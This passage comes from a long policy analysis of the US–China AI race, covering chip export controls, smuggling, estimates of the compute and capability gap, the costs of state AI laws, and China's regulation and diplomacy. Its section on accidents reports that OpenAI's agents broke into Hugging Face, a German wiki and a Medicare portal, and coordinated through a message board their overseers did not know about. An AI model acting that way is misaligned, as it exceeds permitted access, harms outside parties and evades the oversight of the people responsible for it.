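| AI OVERWATCH Act | Gives Congress power over chip exports and bans Blackwell sales to China for 18 months | In the defence bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Makes companies track their chips | In the defence bill, not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Presses allies to sell China fewer chipmaking tools | In the defence bill in a softer form, not yet law |

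The proposed ban on Blackwell, the generation after the H200, would leave the H200 available case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). It would mostly stop a president from allowing Blackwell sales to China, as Trump did with the H200.

### How chips get through

Stockpiling is the simplest way around a control, and it is legal. Chinese companies bought chips in bulk whenever they expected new limits, and a chip works for years. Each control therefore takes full effect only after the stockpiled chips have aged.

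Smugglers buy chips through companies in third countries and resell them in China. Trade records show signs of this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. The Chip Security Act targets this trade, since a seller who must track a chip will notice when it leaves its data centre.

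Chinese chip designers have also used foreign factories. In 2024 analysts took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors and found a part made by TSMC. TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei and had apparently made the part for another customer. BIS now presumes that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless an approved designer ordered it or the factory can show otherwise. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways a factory can show this.

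Renting abroad may have become the largest route. Technopolis News reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the remote-access rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. At an assumed $30,000 for each H100-equivalent, the lower figure represents about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the median estimate for everything smuggled up to 2025. Not all the lost sales would have served Chinese customers, but the forecast suggests that the rule matters more than most arguments about the H200, which brought Nvidia $2.4 billion in its best quarter.

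### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute differ partly because they count different chips. The usual estimate, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, comes from customs records and includes chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner instead and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. That count leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

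The same analysis provides figures for judging how much smuggling matters. Google owned 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of roughly 20 million. Chinese companies openly owned about 1 million of these, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 14.2 million.

| Smuggled chips (H100-equivalents) | China's total | Share of world compute | Five American companies compared with China |
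|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 million | 5% | 14 times |
| 290,000 | 1.3 million | 6% | 11 times |
| 660,000 | 1.7 million | 8% | 9 times |
| 1.6 million | 2.6 million | 13% | 5 times |

Parrack's case for a slowdown rests on a ninefold advantage. That figure is close to the middle of the range, but enforcement alone could change it substantially. Rented chips would lower every figure in the last column.

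Huawei cannot yet make up the difference. It has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least by rated speed, but this happened because official Nvidia exports paused. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. If Nvidia's output doubled each year, a fall from 4% to 1% over two years would mean Huawei's output did not grow. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

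Huawei seems to be short of memory and factory capacity, not customers, so selling Nvidia's chips to China would mostly add to the country's compute instead of holding Huawei back.

### The gap in months

At the recent American pace of about 1.17 points a month, the leads on the Epoch Capabilities Index convert roughly into months:

| Date | American lead in points | In months, at the recent pace |
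|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 | 22 |
| January 2025 | 3 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 9 | 8 |
| July 2026 | 5 | 4 |

The figure for 2023 is the least reliable, because American models may have been improving at a different pace then.

In July 2026, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, estimated a larger lead of six to nine months, averaged across models, and said it would have been 12 to 18 months without distillation (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic wants tighter controls, but a smaller estimate of the present lead might have alarmed Congress more.

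In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. These results don't convert directly into a lead in months, but they show that a single figure for the gap can mislead, because a Chinese model can be close behind on exam questions and much further behind on long practical tasks.

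The measures also differ in which models they compare. An index can only score models that outsiders can use. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release, so an index that left it out could have made China look closer than it was. Chinese companies may hold models back too, though they have had more reason to publish quickly to win users. Some Chinese developers may also train for particular benchmarks, and distillation helps most with the skills it targets, which are often the ones benchmarks measure.

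Even if the score measured capability perfectly, people could dispute how to convert a gap in points into months. A five-point gap is about four months at the recent pace, but would be only two if progress were twice as fast. China could then appear to be catching up when the gap is measured in months, even though it was still five points behind the frontier.

### Why so much compute buys so few months

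A sevenfold or ninefold advantage sounds as if it should buy years. It does not, mainly because the compute behind frontier models grows so quickly that a rival soon has what the leader had a short time ago. If the leader has R times as much compute, and the amount used grows by a factor of G each year, the follower's delay is

months behind = 12 × ln(R) ÷ ln(G)

The training compute of notable models has grown 4.3-fold a year. If better algorithms also triple what each operation achieves every year, and both countries get them at the same time, the effective growth is 4.3 × 3 = 12.9:

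| American advantage in compute | Compute growth alone | With shared algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times (one leading lab against another) | 10 months | 6 months |
| 7.2 times (72% against 10%) | 16 months | 9 months |
| 9 times (Parrack's estimate) | 18 months | 10 months |

The top row is the fairest comparison because laboratories, not whole countries, build models. Much of the American total belongs to companies that use it for other things, and Epoch AI notes that a lot of the world's AI compute is used outside the top frontier labs. Six to ten months is close to Chhabra's estimate. The tripling is an assumption and the match may be luck, but the calculation shows that a narrow model gap is not evidence that the compute gap is small or harmless.

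Benchmark scores don't reflect everything a lab needs compute for. A lab with few chips may train a model that scores well but be unable to serve many customers. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though low prices and weaker demand probably explain part of the difference.

### What China would have without controls

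The lead shrank fastest between September 2023 and January 2025, even though the controls were already in force. The near-parity of early 2025 is partly the result of a loophole in the first set of rules. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia could sell to China until BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. The wider lead of late 2025 is consistent with a chip shortage that had begun to take effect, and the narrower lead of July 2026 is consistent with smuggling, renting or distillation. All of these explanations are plausible, and four data points are too few to choose between them.

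Nvidia's past sales are a better starting point. In 2023 the company told investors that China usually accounted for 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had ended up with that share of the world's compute without controls, instead of 10%, it would have 2 to 2.5 times as much as it does. By the formula above, the extra compute would have gained China 3 to 7.5 months, which is most of the lead on some estimates and about half of it on others.

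The true effect could be smaller. Chinese AI companies have less money than American ones, so some might not have bought the chips even if they could. But Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are rich, and more chips would have let the smaller companies serve more customers and earn more. Since early 2026, Beijing's own import limits have also kept chips out. Georgetown University's Jacob Feldgoise, quoted by Technopolis News, says Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than go on relying on Nvidia's better ones. Lifting the American controls would not end the part of the shortage caused by Beijing's limits.

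Chinese developers have said that a shortage of chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to having less training compute. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American labs devoted enormous amounts of compute to next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its compute to meet customers' demands. He gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years.

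Chinese developers can use such statements to excuse a weak model. But the statements deserve some weight because they also give Washington a reason to keep controls that those developers should want lifted.

The main counterargument is that scarcity has made Chinese companies more inventive. DeepSeek's V3 is a clear example. The H800's slow links left chips waiting for data, so DeepSeek's engineers reserved part of each chip for communication and wrote unusually low-level code to run it. They would have had much less reason to do this with H100s. Other savings, such as using only a small part of the model for each token, appeal to any company that pays for compute, and American labs pursue them too.

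An efficient method also closes the gap only while its inventor keeps it secret. If a method doubles what a chip can do and both countries use it, the American lab still has 3.5 times as much effective compute. DeepSeek published most of its methods, so chip shortages may have sped up AI everywhere. That ought to worry people who support controls so that AI developers can be more cautious.

The controls have probably helped China's chip industry. Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips when they could get them, and the controls gave Huawei customers it would have struggled to win. But China's semiconductor programme began long before the 2022 controls, and Washington had already cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. So far the industry has plenty of demand but produces only a few per cent of Nvidia's output. If Epoch's forecast is right, then until at least 2028 the controls on memory and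 chipmaking tools will hurt Huawei more than the guaranteed demand helps it. That would change if China made a breakthrough in memory, or if the allies that make the tools loosened their export controls.

### When AI does the research

The calculation of six to ten months assumed that both countries get the same algorithms at the same time. If each lab had to discover everything for itself, the one with more compute would pull further ahead every year. At Parrack's estimate that a leading American lab does research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one, the lead would grow by almost six months a year:

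12 − 12 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 5.7

The gap has not grown as predicted, so either ideas and answers must still cross the Pacific quickly, or the speed advantage must be smaller than claimed.

Both conditions could change as AI takes over more of the research. A human team can use only so many chips well, but a lab whose researchers are AI models can use extra chips to run more researchers. If research speed became proportional to compute, a lab with 3.5 times the chips would work 3.5 times as fast, and the lead would grow by 8.6 months a year. Labs could also keep more of their discoveries secret, because those made by their own models wouldn't have to appear in a paper or leave with an employee who changes jobs.

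Research speed will probably not become fully proportional to compute. Some experiments take weeks regardless of how many researchers there are, and a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Still, compute is likely to matter more than the current gap between models, which a spy could close by copying one set of weights.

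## What regulation costs in speed

Estimates of the American lead in models run from about four months to nine. A rule that costs American developers a week hardly matters in a contest with China, while one that costs them half a year could use up most of the lead. The amount of paperwork is a poor guide to the difference. It matters more whether a company has to wait before releasing a model, and whether its researchers have to wait too:

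| Kind of rule | Delays release? | Delays research? | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hardly | Hardly | Days a year |
| Testing before release | Yes, by the length of the test | Only if researchers cannot use the model meanwhile | Weeks to months per model |
| Power to block release | Yes, with no fixed limit | Only if it covers training or internal use | From nothing to cancellation |
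| Security duties | Somewhat | Yes, while the company rebuilds its systems | Weeks, then some loss of speed |
| Cap on research compute | Yes, in time | Yes, by design | Months a year |

American states have mostly passed disclosure laws. The evidence on other kinds of rules comes from other industries and from times when AI companies stopped their own work.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and omits the earlier bill's annual audits and shutdown requirement, according to the law firm ZwillGen. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the two laws have almost the same scope. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and define a "large"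 developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million.

Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from a Washington think tank, compares the details:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
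| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act includes a waiting period. In California a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, but it can write most of it while the model is still training. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and developers have until 1 January to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue.

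AI has kept advancing under these laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes "striking advances" in mathematics and coding in the year after SB 53 passed. That makes a large slowdown unlikely, but a small one would be undetectable, because nobody knows how fast the same companies would have moved without the law. The American lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index did shrink from 9 points in November 2025 to 5 in July 2026, mostly while SB 53 was in force. Distillation and smuggled chips are likelier causes than the law, because it is hard to see how a duty to publish documents would have narrowed the lead.

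California's law could still slow AI developers further, because the state has not yet decided how detailed the safety frameworks must be or how officials should sort incident reports. These early choices will probably shape the law for years, according to the Carnegie report.

### What compliance costs

The nearest official estimate is for a rule BIS proposed under President Biden, which would have required developers of large models to report to the government every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that BIS expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Trade groups called that far too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots to estimate the first year's work as a company's compliance officer would. The estimates were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude.

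Using the same method, AEI's *Why New York's new AI legislation is problematic* estimates that an earlier version of the RAISE Act would have required between 1,070 and 2,810 hours of work in the first year, or about one full-time employee.

Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic". Official figures are not much better. When Congress's auditors reviewed 200 government estimates of paperwork in 2018, they found one $270 million too low and another 12 million hours too high. But even large errors would not change the conclusion for frontier developers. At $100.61 an hour, the wage California's economists used for lawyers, 2,810 hours cost about $283,000. If the true cost were ten times as high, it would still be less than 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest "large" developer.

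Tests for dangerous capabilities cost more than paperwork. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* allows $25 million for them, somewhat more than the combined budgets of two non-profits that do similar work. The blog puts this at about 0.1% of the cost of training GPT-6, using a forecast of $25 billion to $75 billion. That forecast looks much too high for a single training run. By the conversion used earlier, GPT-6 Astra's run cost roughly $1.6 billion to $3.2 billion, which makes the tests about 1%. People at AI labs also gave the blog a figure of 1%, but they reasoned that most of the burden would be staff time, complexity and delay.

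The blog adds another 1% for the next round of likely demands, such as outside audits. Losing 2% of its training compute would delay a company by only five days, by the formula used earlier for a 10% loss. But 2% more chips would not make up for a two-month wait.

Critics of the RAISE Act have mainly objected to delay. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* argues that developers improve models by testing and revising them quickly, and that fixed requirements before release conflict with this process. It warns that everything built on the models would slow down too. The coalition was objecting to an earlier version of the bill, and New York dropped the requirement for outside evaluation before the governor signed it. Some sceptics of regulation support rules that require only disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated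 transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Rules for the businesses that *use* AI are much more expensive. California's economists estimate that new privacy rules, which also cover automated decisions, would cost about $3.4 billion in the first year. The state's privacy law covers 52,326 businesses, while the proposed BIS rule would cover at most 15 companies. According to Astral Codex Ten, laws like Colorado's, which requires yearly checks for algorithmic discrimination, are more likely to help China than safety rules for frontier labs are. If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries gain power by spreading a technology through the economy, rules for businesses that use AI could do the most damage.

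### Evidence from Europe

People who expect regulation to be costly often cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

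The comparison is sensible because anything that affected both markets equally cancels out. But American start-ups with European customers also had to follow the GDPR, which would hide part of its effect. If investors moved money from Europe to America, the gap between the two would instead overstate Europe's loss. The study also covers only the first months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

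*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studies products instead of investment. It finds that the GDPR drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and that the number of new apps entering the store fell by half.

Both findings concern small companies, for which a lawyer is a serious expense. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt such companies from their heavier duties, and OpenAI or Google can spread the cost of compliance over billions of dollars in revenue. Investors' dislike of uncertainty may still affect frontier developers, because they need enormous amounts of outside capital. There is little sign of this so far, and Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its own six-week delay.

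Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, makes the broadest version of the European argument in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report for the European Commission. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Only four of the world's fifty largest technology companies were European. Nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

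Draghi did not isolate the effect of regulation, and he also blamed scarce risk capital, expensive energy and a market divided along national lines. Europe had fallen behind in the internet business long before it passed the GDPR or the AI Act. His findings are stronger evidence against accumulating overlapping laws than against any single law. The United States could repeat that mistake if many states wrote conflicting rules for frontier models, but California and New York ended up with nearly identical thresholds.

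### What accidents cost

Weak safeguards can slow a company too. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI halted much of its own research. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold, and OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

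OpenAI said it paused AI training for two weeks. Agents had cooperated for months through a message board its staff didn't know about (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Anthropic also paused some of its training after incidents with agents (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). In late September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company had planned to launch its next model in October (The Irish Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

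A lack of rules does not fully explain all this, because SB 53 had been in force for six months when the agents attacked. A mandatory test before release would not have stopped them either, because they were running inside the company. The episode supports requiring companies to secure and monitor internal work. OpenAI would have spent some of the same time meeting those requirements, but earlier and on a schedule it could plan.

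Those duties slow research for as long as they apply. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If every research chip were doing monitored work, a company would have 1 ÷ 1.2, or 83%, of its old capacity left for research. Under the rough square-root relation between compute and research speed, research would be about 9% slower, which loses the company about a month a year. The real loss is smaller because much of the work needs no monitoring, but it could still easily exceed the loss from everything SB 53 requires.

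Parrack compares a lab to a runner who finishes sooner by not sprinting at the start. Whether this works depends on how much time sprinting wastes. Suppose a lab that races loses two months a year to accidents and failed runs, and a steadier lab loses none. The steady lab breaks even at

(12 − 2) ÷ 12 = 83%

of the racing lab's speed. If care prevents only half of the setbacks, the steady lab loses one month and has to work at 10 ÷ 11, or 91%, of full speed. A slowdown of 10% or so might therefore cost nothing. To make up for halving its speed, a lab would have to avoid six months of setbacks a year, and Parrack puts OpenAI's losses in 2026 at "weeks to months".

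Some of the damage fell on outsiders. OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki and got into a non-public portal for Australian Medicare statistics. A company has little reason to count such harm when it decides how fast to move, which is an argument for regulation even where caution slows the company down. Astral Codex Ten adds that a worse accident could provoke a reaction like the one aviation faced after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A modest rule that made such an accident less likely could therefore protect the American lead.

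### A 60-day test before release

A simple example shows how much a rule's effect depends on its design. Suppose the leading American company is six months ahead of its Chinese rival and finishes two models a year, and that the law requires a 60-day test of each model before release. Assume also that China advances at a constant speed, as fast as American companies did before the law.

| During each test | Research time lost per year | Research lead after one year | After three years |
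|---|---|---|---|
| Research continues with the new model | None | 6 months | 6 months |
| Research continues with older models only | 20 days | 5.3 months | 4 months |
| Research stops | 120 days | 2.1 months | Gone after 18 months |

If the company continues research with the new model, the public sees American models four months ahead instead of six, but the company keeps its six-month lead in research.

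The middle row resembles Amodei's proposed speed limit and assumes that the new model makes research 20% faster. The company gets as much done in 60 days with the old model as it would in 50 with the new one, so each test sets it back ten days. This delay grows as AI takes over more of the research. If each new model doubled the speed of research, each test would set the company back 30 days, and the lead would be gone in about three years.

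The results change again if the Chinese company copies. If it makes half of its progress by itself in the toy model used earlier (g = 12, h = 6, k = 1), the American lead is also six months. If American research stops during tests, American progress falls from 12 units a year to about 8, and the lead settles at 8 − 6 = 2 units instead of disappearing, which is two months of progress at the old American speed or three at the new one. If research continues and China can copy only released models, China gets each model 60 days later. The gap between public models shrinks to four months at first but eventually returns to six, and the American lead in research grows to eight. Lifland and colleagues count on a similar effect from slower American development.

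That advantage depends on security, because a spy who steals the weights during the test gets the model before American customers do. Two months is also long enough for a Chinese company to win some business, though its best model would still be four months behind, so it would have to compete on price or openness. Other American companies are a greater commercial threat to the company whose model is waiting, but their models have to go through the same test.

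A power to block release is harder to quantify because nobody knows how often an agency would use it. If the agency blocked one model in five for six months, the average delay would be 36 days per model. But the blocked company would lose six months while its American competitors carried on, so the block would hurt the national lead much less than it hurt that company. The danger to the lead grows if the agency is slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which uses the Federal Aviation Administration as its model for AI regulation, cites drug approval as a system that cannot keep up. Drug approval typically takes seven to eight years, and no lead in AI would survive a wait that long.

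### Caps that nobody has tried

Nobody has observed a frontier lab under a binding cap on research compute, so opponents who cite European start-ups and supporters who cite the low cost of disclosure are both extrapolating when they predict a cap's effects. OpenAI's pause is the nearest thing to an experiment, but it was voluntary and short, it coincided with the rebuilding of the company's research systems, and the company did not publish how much its research slowed.

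The uncertainty is large enough to decide the argument. Take the cap considered earlier, which cuts capabilities research from 66% of a company's compute to 15%. How much this slows research depends on the power *a* that relates speed to compute. Parrack's figures imply about 0.5, but they are estimates. Against a rival whose speed does not change, the results would be:

| *a* | Research speed under the cap | Lead lost in a year |
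|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 64% | 4.3 months |
| 0.5 | 48% | 6.3 months |
| 0.7 | 35% | 7.8 months |

If the United States started with a six-month lead, it would still be ahead after a year in the first case but behind in the other two. The table probably overstates the loss from a slowdown, because copying would reduce that loss and growth in the company's total compute would loosen the cap. It still suggests that the light burden of SB 53 is weak evidence about how burdensome a cap would be.

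California may provide the first real test. On 7 December 2026 State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would limit the share of compute that companies use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models in research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the bill and expects it could "seriously slow down capabilities progress", which is its purpose. A draft federal law could override SB 27. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

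## Whether China would race on, restrain itself or make a deal

Under a cap on research compute like California's, the United States would lose its lead only if China kept advancing. Speaker Johnson is sure it would. Vice President JD Vance, asked about pausing dangerous AI development, said he did not know and wondered whether China would pause too, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026).

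### Content rules and registration

China does hold its AI companies back in some ways, and it began earlier than the United States. Its main rules arrived in three steps:

- **Recommendation algorithms.** Rules issued at the end of 2021 made companies register influential algorithms and let users switch off personalised recommendations.
- **Synthetic media.** From January 2023, companies had to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video.
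- **Generative AI.** The Interim Measures of August 2023 cover chatbots and similar services. If a service could sway public opinion, the company has to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering it to the public.

A technical standard from February 2024 shows that the assessment mostly measured whether a model gave acceptable answers and refused the right questions. A company had to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list, but no more than 5% of the questions on a list it was supposed to answer. Violations of "core socialist values" came first among the risks, followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and breaches of people's rights. The standard mentioned AI that deceives people, copies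 itself or helps to make weapons, but set no pass mark for any of these.

The Interim Measures also exempt AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China. Registration therefore delays release but not research, since a company can keep training its next model while it waits.

Beijing has thus restrained its own companies, accepting slower releases to keep control of what people read. But this is weak evidence of whether it would restrain them over dangerous capabilities, because a model can answer every political question as Beijing wants and still be very good at breaking into computer systems.

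### The law China has yet to write

China still has no single national law on AI (Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026)). On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on one. It would also set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems and require developers to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities (ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026)).

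Life-cycle standards could close the gap in the Interim Measures, depending on their details, because a model's life cycle begins well before its public release. Wang also promised transition periods, guidance to ease the burden on companies, and "sandboxes" where companies can experiment under supervision. These promises suggest that Beijing, like Washington, worries about slowing its industry.

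### What Beijing and the labs want

Beijing's main AI programme aims to spread the use of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% uptake by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in fields from factories to public services. The plan fits Jeffrey Ding's view that a technology makes a country powerful by spreading through its economy. It also fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that China was not racing to AGI in 2025. But the latest five-year plan, which also promotes AI Plus, calls for "extraordinary measures" to make China technologically self-reliant, according to *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026).

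Lin argues that competition between companies drives Chinese AI as much as the state does. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. More than thirty provincial governments back rival companies, sometimes against Beijing's priorities. If Lin is right, Chinese companies would keep competing without Beijing's encouragement unless it ordered them to stop. Beijing would then have to enforce the order on provinces that compete with one another, though it could start by using the registration system.

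The spending figures support the same conclusion. The national AI fund that China set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan. A month later, Alibaba alone promised more than six times as much, 380 billion yuan over three years, for AI and cloud computing. This comparison understates the state's role because it leaves out provincial funding and cheap electricity. China also cannot buy all the chips it wants, so low spending is weak evidence of low ambition.

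The leading labs are more ambitious than the AI Plus plan. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told 36Kr in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and said the final goal was a superintelligence that improves itself. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, hopes its next model will handle all of its own training, and that Tencent's chief AI scientist regards self-improving AI as "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Wu seems to be an exception. If the impression is right, these companies could pursue the technology hard while worrying less than Amodei does about losing control of it.

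### Xi's speech and the Qiushi essay

Chinese officials have become more open about that danger. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should pursue open innovation, take risks seriously, keep AI controllable and improve global governance. A week later Zhong Yan (2026) wrote in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, that loss of control is a real risk. Zhong blamed American neglect of safety for a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and criticised the European Union for regulating so strictly that it hurts innovation.

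The journal itself went further in November. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

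But Qing wants governance to speed up until it catches up with the technology, with better tools for finding risks and responding to emergencies, and does not ask anyone to slow down (Qiushi's website, in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026)). The essay calls for safety "red lines" and for keeping AI under human control, which an agreement with the United States could build on. It also rejects any single model of regulation and wants cooperation to start with less sensitive matters such as disaster relief and public health, whereas a limit on frontier training would be highly sensitive.

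An essay in a party journal is also easy to publish and commits no company to anything. It does show Chinese officials that they may discuss the risk, which matters in a system where people watch for such signals. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers had been preparing for some of these risks before Amodei's warning, so the concern is probably not just a show for foreigners.

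### China's own export controls

China also restricts exports of AI technology. In August 2020 it added speech synthesis and content recommendation based on user data to its list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. The Trump administration was then pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the change meant ByteDance would need Beijing's permission to include TikTok's recommendation algorithm in a sale.

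This is an outward restriction of the kind that Chinese officials condemn when Washington uses it. Qing Yuan's essay criticises "certain countries" for repeated unilateral export controls. The Chinese list is much milder in practice than the American chip rules, since Chinese labs still publish strong models that anyone abroad can download. Still, the list shows that the Chinese government thinks it has something worth protecting. A licensing system could also be useful if the two countries ever agreed to keep the most dangerous model weights from spreading.

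### How Chinese commentators read the American debate

Many Chinese commentators see Amodei and Johnson as being on the same side. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes experts who consider both positions ways to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He predicted that no American company would slow down. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said Americans assume that others "will do to them what they would do to others".

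Ma's prediction was too cynical, because Anthropic later postponed a training run by six weeks. But his suspicion has a basis, because Amodei asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation in the same essay as the slowdown, and he has said openly that he wants democracies to stay ahead. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that the United States would gain.

The newspaper's experts do not set policy, and it often prints the harshest view of America, but others have expressed similar views. Before the September talks, a social media account tied to the state broadcaster warned that safety negotiations could become another attempt at containment (Thorbecke (2026), *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). When an American meeting party advisers in Beijing mentioned the nuclear agreements of the Cold War as a precedent, one of them replied, "That did not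 end well for the Soviet Union" (Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*).

### A deal that China could accept

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, start from this suspicion. They argue that China will not agree to pace AI if the agreement leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to offer a deal in which both countries slow down, and to threaten to throttle Chinese AI if Beijing refuses. In their subtitle, they call this trading "throttling for pacing".

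What counts as permanent second place depends on how the deal defines slowing down. Take Parrack's estimate that an American lab has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and does research 1.9 times as fast:

| Both countries accept | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|
| A halt at today's capabilities | Frozen for as long as the halt lasts |
| The same percentage cut in research compute | American labs stay 1.9 times as fast, so China still cannot catch up by its own research |
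| The same amount of research compute for each lab | Equal speed, so the lead lasts unless China copies |
| The same ceiling on capability | China reaches the ceiling later, then draws level |

By Goldstein and Salib's reasoning, China should reject the first two and might hesitate over the third. If the fourth set the ceiling at the level of current American models, China would reach parity within roughly four to nine months at the recent American pace of progress, which is what Johnson fears. The United States would still have several times as many chips, so it could run far more copies of equally good models. China may see that as remaining in second place, in which case it would want chips as part of the deal.

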